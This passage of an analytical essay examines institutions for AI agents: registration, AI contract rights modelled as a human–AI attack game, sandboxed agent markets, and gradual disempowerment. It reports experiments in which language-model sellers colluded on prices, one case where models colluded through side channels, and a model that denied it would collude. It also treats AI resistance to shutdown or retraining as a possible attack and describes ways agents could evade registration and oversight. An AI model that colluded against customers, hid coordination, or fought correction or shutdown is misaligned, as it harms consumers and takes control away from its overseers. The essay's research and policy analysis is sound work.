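The argument is most convincing for agents that have different goals, no reachable owner and work that is hard to check. Such agents may well struggle to form large organisations, but people also worry about other kinds of agents.

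### Making agents visible to the law

Hadfield, who warned about "invisible law-free" agents, wants to build institutions because she thinks people can't govern agents they can't identify. She and Koh compare registering agents with registering people. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its subjects to make them easier to tax and conscript. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or use the courts. Registration can serve the state, the person registered, or both.

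Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might license agents for work in fields such as law and finance, much as they license human professionals. They also ask whether some agents would be too dangerous to allow into markets. Because rules can't cover everything, Hadfield and Koh want developers to build agents that can recognise and follow a community's norms. A translation agent with this ability would ask before cutting a joke from the museum's guide, even if the contract didn't mention jokes.

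They are more cautious about permanent records. In one model they cite, where agents can erase or falsify their histories, cooperation always breaks down if the agents are long-lived but can sometimes survive if their lifespans are moderate. A lasting identity is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation if its holder can tamper with the record.

### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped develop the A-corp proposal, go further and argue that AI systems roughly as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They aim to protect humans, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

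The model assumes that an AI system has goals that partly conflict with people's, plans strategically, and could win or lose a fight with humanity. It treats humanity as one player and AIs as another. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. For humans, shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

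| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs rest on the assumptions that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked, and that a war started by both sides destroys the most. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, so humans and AIs both attack. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

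A right not to be deleted might help, but only under some payoffs. Suppose humans exploit the AIs' work without destroying them. The AIs must get more than 1,000 points to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone. If a successful one-sided attack is worth 5,000 points, the AIs could get 1,500 and humans 3,500. If it were worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because honoring it would leave them worse off.

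Contracts create new value. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. Courts can enforce each small bargain, although they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity.

The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is too optimistic. With a discount factor of d, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If each exchange is worth even 0.1 percent less than the one before, the series is worth only 3,000 points, so attacking is better. More frequent or more valuable exchanges would make peace easier to sustain, while an AI that expected to be replaced soon would have less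 reason to hold off attacking.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it has gained from earlier trade. If the attacker could keep those gains, 1,667 peaceful exchanges would provide no protection, because it would still face the same choice as at the start, between 5,000 points now and the value of future trade.

Even when peaceful trade is worth more than attacking, each side still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack (a stag hunt). If trade is worth 6,000 points in total, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large. They would also grant AIs rights early, while the AIs are still weak, because giving up some control would be a sacrifice and therefore a believable sign of peaceful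 intentions.

They accept that rights could increase the danger if an AI used its income to become so powerful that it neither feared people nor needed them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to keep records of its computing use, and the law could forbid it from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Such penalties would be possible because an AI with property would have something to lose.

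The model treats all AIs as one player, so it can't show how these rights would affect relations between them. Agents that could enforce contracts with people could presumably also enforce contracts with one another, including contracts that harm people. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the first AI systems of this kind might act as one anyway if they were copies with identical goals. In that case, contract rights would do little to unite them further, but owning property would still make them more powerful.

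### Separate markets for agents

A different approach is to let agents trade but limit how far problems in their markets can spread. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents deal with one another. They classify these economies by whether people designed them and by how easily money and problems can cross into the human economy. They think the world is drifting towards a large, unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the human economy.

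Their main worry is a crisis that moves too fast for people to stop. In the 2010 "flash crash", automated trading probably worsened a collapse that, according to Hadfield and Koh, wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. If agents used their own currency and people oversaw its exchange for ordinary money, a sudden collapse in the agents' market would do less damage outside it.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market for studying such problems before they affect real customers. Leading models produced good results under ideal conditions, but these worsened as the market grew, and problems such as manipulation appeared.

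A completely sealed market would be useless to the museum, which needs to send money in and get its translation out. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that no single company or government controls how open the agent economy is. A business that kept its agents behind a barrier could lose customers to one that didn't. Currency controls wouldn't stop agents from passing on stolen data or attacking a computer outside the market.

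### Cooperation against customers

Institutions that help agents trust each other can also help them cooperate against everyone else. The clearest evidence comes from pricing experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating with the other seller. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

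The competitive price was 1.47. If both sellers charged it, neither would gain in a single period by changing only its own price. A single owner of both products would have charged 1.92. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually mean more units sold, the agents charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. When the instructions instead repeated the importance of profit, the agents charged more, sometimes above 1.92. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

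In February 2026 they repeated the second version with GPT-5.2, again 21 times. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were 22 percent above the competitive level. A follow-up paper found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several periods. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged more. Repeated dealing therefore worked much as it does between honest traders, except that it led to higher prices for customers.

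Making the agents less patient should weaken this arrangement, because future punishment would matter less to them. In 2025 Fish and colleagues told agents using the first version to prefer earlier profits to later ones. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. The agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future.

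The agents colluded imperfectly. When the researchers paired sellers with different instructions, the one told about the benefits of low prices charged less and earned more, though both still charged more than the competitive price. The experiment also used a simple market. In a real one, customers' own agents might push prices down by comparing more sellers, as Hadfield and Koh suggest. The danger also extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell divided the markets between them.

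Better ways for agents to commit to agreements could make a cartel much harder to break. Suppose five translation agents agree to charge $300 instead of $200, and each deposits $1,000 in a smart contract, which it forfeits if it advertises a lower price. A program can easily check the advertised prices, so none of the five gains by undercutting the others for a single job. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to fix prices, but an ordinary smart contract carries out its code whether or not the agreement is legal.

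Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models could also communicate in other ways and used them to collude. Human owners may not know this is happening. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. A seller could ask the same question in good faith and still overcharge customers.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any agent breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, spending and taxes. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. If AI systems do the work and make more of the spending decisions, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want.

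Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might remain rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until many couldn't afford basic needs. Pressure in one area would add to pressure in others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence governments. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't prevent this, because each owner could have good reasons to replace people.

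The scenario is a problem for Salib and Goldstein because the peaceful trade they describe depends on people having something to sell. They reply that human work could remain valuable even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research, and translating the museum's guide would take it an hour. It gains by paying a person $200 to do the translation. But Salib and Goldstein admit that this fails if keeping people alive uses up a resource, such as energy, that is worth more to the AI than those people's work. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long human labour will keep its value and what will be scarce when AIs can do most jobs.

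*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI to keep improving, but their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

Better institutions for agents could speed up this process by removing one reason to deal with people rather than agents. But refusing to build them wouldn't stop a company from replacing its staff with agents it controls. Refusing might even favour the largest companies, which can keep more of their dealings in-house and have less need to trust other owners' agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cheaper coordination causes a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones spread across many industries.

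### What each institution gives to overseers

The effect on human control depends on the institution. Some institutions that help agents trust each other also give people new information or power, while others give people almost nothing.

| Institution | What it gives agents | What it gives human overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents and owners | Partners that know whom to sue | A responsible person for each agent, and the power to remove an agent from the register |
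| Revocable credentials | Proof of skills or past work | The power to withdraw that proof, if the issuer cooperates |
| Contract and property rights | Enforceable promises and income of their own | Property to seize after misconduct, but less control over what agents can buy |
| Deposit with a regulated company | Credible promises without a reputation | Money for victims and a company they can give orders to |
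| Deposit in a smart contract | Credible promises without a court | Often a public record of payments, but usually no way to stop them |
| Attestation | Proof of which program a partner is running | The same proof, if agents have to share it |
| Private signing keys and programs that read each other | Proof of who sent a message, and conditional promises | Little or nothing, unless they can read the messages and programs |

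A register gives overseers the most direct control, if others refuse to deal with agents removed from it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that governments might ban transactions with unregistered agents. Banks and hosting companies would probably comply, since governments can find and fine them. Agents that need only each other's help could ignore the ban, especially if they run on computers that their owner controls.

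People also can't prevent agents from trusting one another by declining to build institutions. The agents at OpenAI, for example, set up their own signing keys. Overseers may do better to make registered dealing so useful that honest owners have little reason to use private alternatives, and then treat large unregistered groups as a warning sign. This wouldn't catch registered sellers that kept prices high without exchanging messages, so regulators would still have to monitor prices.

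The power to revoke also becomes harder to use as people grow more dependent on agents. Removing one translation agent would inconvenience a few museums, but removing every copy of a model that runs hospitals and payment systems could do more damage than the misconduct. Salib and Goldstein recognise that legal rights might be hard to withdraw once agents are part of everyday life, but they expect people to unite against AIs after a frightening attack. If people lose influence gradually, there might never be an event that unites them.
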